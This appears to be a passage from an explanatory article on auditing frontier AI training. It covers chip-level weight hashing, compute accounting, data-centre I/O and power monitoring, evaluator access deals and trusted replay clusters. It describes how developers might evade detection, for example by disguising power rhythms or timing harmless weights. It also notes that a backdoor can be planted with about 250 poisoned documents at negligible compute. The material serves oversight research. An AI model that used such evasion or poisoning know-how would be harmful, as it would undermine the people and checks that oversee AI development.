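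### Finding training that nobody logged

A developer could secretly train a second model, or use one to generate training data for the first. Neither would appear in the log the auditor receives. To find such training, the auditor has to start from the computing hardware and ask the developer to explain what that hardware was used for.

Shavit worked out a scheme for this in 2023. It has four parts:

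1. Software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a training log for every run and must supply the one that explains each hash.
3. The auditor tests these logs with methods like those of proof-of-learning.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for tampering, using a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner.

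Chips have to record hashes of their weights at random moments, because a developer who knew the timing could load harmless weights just beforehand. A hash with no matching training log is evidence of undeclared training. Physical inspections are also necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip may be able to disable its logging, though probably not without leaving marks.

Shavit also gives a formula for how many chips inspectors need to examine. Suppose a developer owns a million H100s, and each stores a hash about once every ten days. Inspectors would need to examine about 24 chips in a month to have a 90% chance of catching a secret run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Like Shavit's calculations, this counts only hashes from the second half of the run, because the first half might be within the legal limit. The sample can be this small because the run would occupy a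 large share of the chips.

For a run a thousandth of that size, the number rises to about 25,000 chips a month. Planting a backdoor could take far less. Training a trillion-weight model on the 250 poisoned documents from the 2025 experiment takes about

420,000 tokens × 6 × 10¹² = 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

which is less than two hours on one H100. No method that looks for missing computing time could notice that in a run of 246 million H100-hours. Only a replay of the affected steps could.

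Shavit is open about what his scheme lacks. Many chips already in use don't have the necessary security features. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and nobody had a reliable way to tell it apart from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. And the scheme depends on a test that can tell a true training log from a forged one, even when the forger has the true log and plenty of computing power. No such test existed in 2023. Shavit's partial answer is that auditors could keep some of their tests secret, since the developer has to commit to its log before knowing which tests it will face.

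The amount of record-keeping is another difficulty. An unexplained hash could belong to any run, so the developer has to keep logs for small experiments too. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to the final training of released models. The other 90% included experiments, basic research and generating training text.

### Counting chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related approach called compute accounting. A data centre's operator registers what its chips do, auditors verify as much of the register as they can, and the operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

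A million H100s provide about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and a run like Grok 4's takes 2.8% of that. To rule out a secret run of the same size, the auditor would have to verify more than 97% of the chips' time. The auditor would also need to know about any chips the developer rents elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

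Several proposals would collect evidence without relying on reports from the developer's own chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident taps that save random samples of the data going in and out of each chip. The auditor would compare these samples with what the declared program should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would put one gateway at the edge of the data centre to hash and timestamp everything that enters or leaves. The developer would later show that its declared work matches those hashes. The gateway, which is still only an outline design, could also help with reinforcement learning by showing whether a logged reply from a website really arrived.

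Training also makes a data centre's power use rise and fall with each step, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this pattern even as its frequency drifts. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

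They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. In its strongest form, this hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, models trained this way needed 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same quality. A secret run would therefore be expensive and risky, although nobody has shown this at a real data centre.

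A power meter can't identify the data or the model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current drawn by a single processor with recordings of declared work. This comparison can flag when the processor does something else, but hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all get about the same score. An auditor can use these methods to decide where to ask for a log, but not to find undeclared documents inside a declared run.

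### What developers and the law now offer

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Illinois is due to require audits of frontier developers from 2028. The EU summary doesn't include the checkpoints or data order an auditor would need to replay training, and a general audit requirement doesn't oblige developers to keep them.

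In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The same month, President Trump presented an accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as CNBC reports in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord left open who pays for this work, what the evaluators can see and whom they report to. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the companies still have considerable control over these terms.

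Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most access of any developer. In October 2026, it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. It therefore can't independently replay the training, because repeating a training step requires knowing the architecture.

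OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Evaluators can get checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the task. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and rollouts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Apollo will see records of interventions in training.

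These are many of the materials a replay needs, but the evaluators are looking for signs that the model misbehaves or that the company's monitoring misses misbehavior. They are not testing whether the weights follow from the records. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

None of these voluntary commitments requires a developer to keep records that an outsider could replay. It would also be hard to write a precise legal requirement today, because the verification of training data, proof of learning and verifiable audits are still unsolved technical problems, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025).

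### A computing cluster both sides trust

Replaying a frontier run would expose the weights, the data, the network's design and the training methods, which are almost everything a developer wants to keep secret. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same information can be essential for judging a model's risks, so redacting it may remove the evidence the auditor needs.

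Shavit proposes using an isolated cluster that both sides trust, which Choi and colleagues also suggest. The developer supplies the files whose hashes it handed over earlier. A program that both sides have agreed on checks the files against the hashes, replays the chosen intervals and tests whether the data meets the rules, and only the results leave the cluster.

The cluster would need about 4,800 H100s to replay 1% of the hypothetical run in a month. They should be the same type of chip as the developer used, or the auditor would have to allow for larger rounding differences. Because the cluster is isolated, the model couldn't contact outside services during the replay, so the auditor would have to rely entirely on recorded replies.

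Both sides must also be convinced that nobody has tampered with the machines, since tampering could leak the developer's weights or let false logs pass the audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Shavit also expects these clusters to be hard to maintain, and suggests looking for tests in which the developer does most of the computing in its own data centre. The neutral cluster could then be much smaller, because it would only have to check the developer's answers.
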